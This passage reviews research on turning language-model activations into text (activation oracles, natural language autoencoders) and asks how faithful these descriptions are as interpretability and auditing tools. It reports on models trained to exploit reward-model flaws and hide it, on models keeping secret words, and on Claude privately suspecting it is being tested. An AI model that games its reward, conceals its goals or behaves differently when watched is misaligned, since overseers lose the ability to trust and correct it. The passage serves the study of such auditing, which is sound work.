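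Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, compared this approach with Patchscopes on six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama-3.1-8B, the trained model averaged 64 per cent and Patchscopes 38 per cent. The trained model had the advantage of receiving the activations of every token in the text, while Patchscopes received only one activation. But Patchscopes had many attempts at each question, because the researchers inserted its activation at every layer in turn and accepted a correct answer from any of them. With one source layer and one target layer, the average for Patchscopes fell to about 10 per cent.

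In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues trained models on a wider range of tasks so that the models could answer arbitrary questions about activations. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training consists of the LatentQA conversations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and predicting the tokens before or after a stretch of activations.

The third ingredient, training a model to recover nearby text, can interfere with answering questions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles for Claude Opus 4.6, first to write out up to 50 tokens that came before an activation and then to answer questions. After two or three million examples of the first task, the oracles in one test tried to reproduce the preceding text instead of answering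 the question.

Small changes to the wording of a question also moved the scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. One oracle, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an oracle can use the question to make up an answer. If we ask whether a model thinks its user is Russian, a plausible "yes" could be a guess.

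### From an activation to text and back

Their main method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), does not use a question. It reverses the usual text autoencoder by encoding a vector as a passage of English and decoding that passage back into a vector. One language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description z. Another, the reconstructor, reads z and computes a vector ĥ that should match h. Both start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h. Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method.

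The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Perfect rebuilding scores 1, and always answering h̄ scores 0.

Training from scratch was unstable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first gave Claude Opus 4.5 pieces of text and asked it what a language model must be "thinking about" where each one stopped. Training the verbalizer and the reconstructor on these guesses gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In the next stage, the verbalizer received a higher reward the closer the reconstructor came to h, while the reconstructor learned to reconstruct h from the verbalizer's descriptions. A penalty kept the descriptions close to their initial style. The FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

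The two parts could have developed a private code that only looks like English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

They also tested whether editing a description could change what the model writes. Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse" instead, then rebuilt a vector from each version. Adding the difference between the two vectors to Claude's activation produced the new rhyme roughly half the time. This is good evidence that Claude had planned a rhyme before it began the second line, because the edit changed what it wrote later.

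### What a good rebuild leaves open

That experiment changed the activation and observed the output, which gives much stronger evidence than a high FVE. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can identify an activation without containing anything true about what the activation does. They imagine a description that lists the apologetic words a state responds to, such as "sorry", and then adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the list, in which case the statement about the model's choice could be false or missing without lowering the score.

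Even when a claim affects the score, the effect may be tiny, possibly even for the claim an auditor cares about most. Suppose that intentions to deceive and to be honest shift a model's activation by equal distances in opposite directions, occur equally often, and account for 1 per cent of the variance. If a description that gets the intention right has an FVE of 0.80, omitting the intention lowers the FVE to 0.79. Stating the wrong intention lowers it to 0.76, because the error along that direction is twice as large as when the intention is omitted, so the squared error is four times as large. If the verbalizer always stated the wrong intention, the reconstructor could learn to treat "honest" as "deceptive" and vice versa, and the score would not fall.

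An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* comes close to this case. The researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from Claude's sincere guesses and the other from statements Claude had deliberately made false. After training, their FVEs were 0.70 and 0.68. Claude Opus 4.8 then checked the descriptions against the text and rated only 7.6 per cent of the first NLA's claims as true, and 0.7 per cent of the second's. The first NLA had started at 21 per cent, so its descriptions became less accurate as its reconstructions improved.

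The false descriptions still contained some truth, because Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to make everything up. These correct quotations may account for much of the score. A network trained to write only the final paragraph of each description, which is about the last token, reached 0.67.

Training removes material that doesn't help rebuild the activation. When the researchers ended every initial description with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. Because it was always the same, it gave no information about any particular activation and used up limited space. A false statement that varies with the text can survive because the reconstructor can use it to rebuild the activation.

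These were small networks with little training data, and the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate. Of its claims, 64 per cent were true for themes, 28 per cent for named things and 24 per cent for details. But its FVE was lower, at 0.61. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for their themes and checking any hypothesis by other means. They found that deleting a true claim raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

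Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, fed descriptions to the reconstructor of a released NLA and measured how close each result came to the actual activation. In all 320 comparisons, the activation's own description gave a closer result than the description of a different conversation. When another model changed a single claim in the description, such as "trademark" to "copyright", the original gave a closer result only 60.2 per cent of the time, and the uncertainty range included the 50 per cent expected from guessing. These changes increased the error by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees.

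The test assumes that the original description is true, which is doubtful when so many claims are false. If the conversation was about neither trademarks nor copyright, there is no reason to expect the reconstructor to favour either. The 60.2 per cent may therefore understate how well the reconstructor responds to truth, but it is still a reason for caution about using the score to check details.

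Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that descriptions lost some useful information during training. They became less helpful for dating old books and for identifying how a model had solved a mathematics problem, even as the rebuilding of activations kept improving. A short final stage that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the descriptions more accurate. Applying the same reward throughout training made them vague and full of hedges, because such descriptions can easily avoid false claims.

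Claims about what a model is thinking are harder to check than claims about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. This suspicion appeared in descriptions of its activations for more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never mentioned it. The rate for real coding sessions was 4 per cent. Making the test prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. The activations evidently vary with how much a prompt resembles a test, but Šekrst and Geld object that this could reflect the prompt's artificial style rather than a belief about being tested.

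### Does the description need the activation?

A description can also be true but reveal only what anyone could learn by reading the input. If the activation contains the input text, the describing model can recover the text and work out the answer from it. Li and colleagues looked for "privileged" information, meaning facts about the target model that are available only from its internal states.

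For their first control, they gave Llama the original text and the question, with no activations. For the second, they trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild text from activations, much as vec2text does from embeddings. An ordinary Llama then answered the question from the rebuilt text. The table shows average accuracy over the six kinds of question.

| What the answering model received | Average accuracy (%) |
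|---|---|
| Activations of every token, after LatentQA training | 64 |
| One activation, inserted into a prompt (Patchscopes) | 38 |
| The original text | 64 |
| Text rebuilt from the activations | 64 |

The activations gave no advantage on average. The trained model may therefore have rebuilt the text, but the benchmark can't confirm this or rule it out. Llama can already name Japan's currency, so recovering only the word "Japan" would be enough to answer.

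For a third control, they gave the target model information that the describing model lacked, by training the target on biographies of invented people, each with a country, a favourite food and so on. The LatentQA model named the right country 72 per cent of the time when these details fitted the stereotypes suggested by the names, but 3 per cent of the time when they shuffled the details among the people. The describing model's answers matched the original, stereotyped details better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. When the people and their details were entirely made up, both methods scored zero on every question.

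The zeros may also have occurred because Li and colleagues read only the first 15 of Llama's 32 layers, before the target model had retrieved the facts. On a later version of the task with at most ten possible answers per question, a linear probe averaged only 25 per cent, so the activations may have contained little information about the answers.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained the describing model on the invented facts. The LatentQA model averaged 24 per cent when the target model had also learned the facts and 27 per cent when it had not. Guessing accounts for part of both scores, but whether the target had learned the facts made no visible difference. The describing model probably identified the name from the activation and supplied the rest from its own training.

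Bazzani and Mossing's results partly address this. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or a writer's native language. For almost all of 32 ways of phrasing the request, it was more accurate with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself. So the descriptions gave Qwen information it could not report from the text. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so a capable enough model could find much of the information there. The descriptions made that information easier to use, which is valuable but different from revealing information that isn't in the text.

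*Would this change your answer?* (2026) sets a harder test. A language model reads a target model's transcript and predicts how the target would have behaved if the prompt had been different. It can make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target's activations, such as an oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. According to Bazzani and Mossing, these tools did not improve predictions over the transcript alone. They suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would do in other circumstances.

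Researchers also use NLAs to investigate models with hidden goals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Its training included documents about a fictitious Oxford study of those flaws. An auditing program with an NLA could find the cause without seeing the training data, and some of the NLA's descriptions named the study. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the audited model, so it had learned about the study too. An auditor may not mind whether the name came from the activation or from the verbalizer's memory, since both result from the same training. One could check by giving the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 and counting how often its descriptions still mentioned the study.

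A test with secret words avoids this problem. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA on the ordinary Qwen3-8B and applied it to versions of Qwen that other researchers had trained to keep a particular word secret. This reuse is reasonable because *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs lose little FVE on lightly retrained versions of a model. The verbalizer had never learned the secrets, yet its descriptions could reveal them, and did so far more often at the start of the model's reply than anywhere else, before the reply could give any hints. This is better evidence of privileged information than a correct answer about a country's currency, because the verbalizer could not have learned the secret word from its own training. For six of the words, including "snow" and "moon", the NLA's descriptions revealed the secret more reliably from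 an early layer than from layer 24, the only layer it had trained on.
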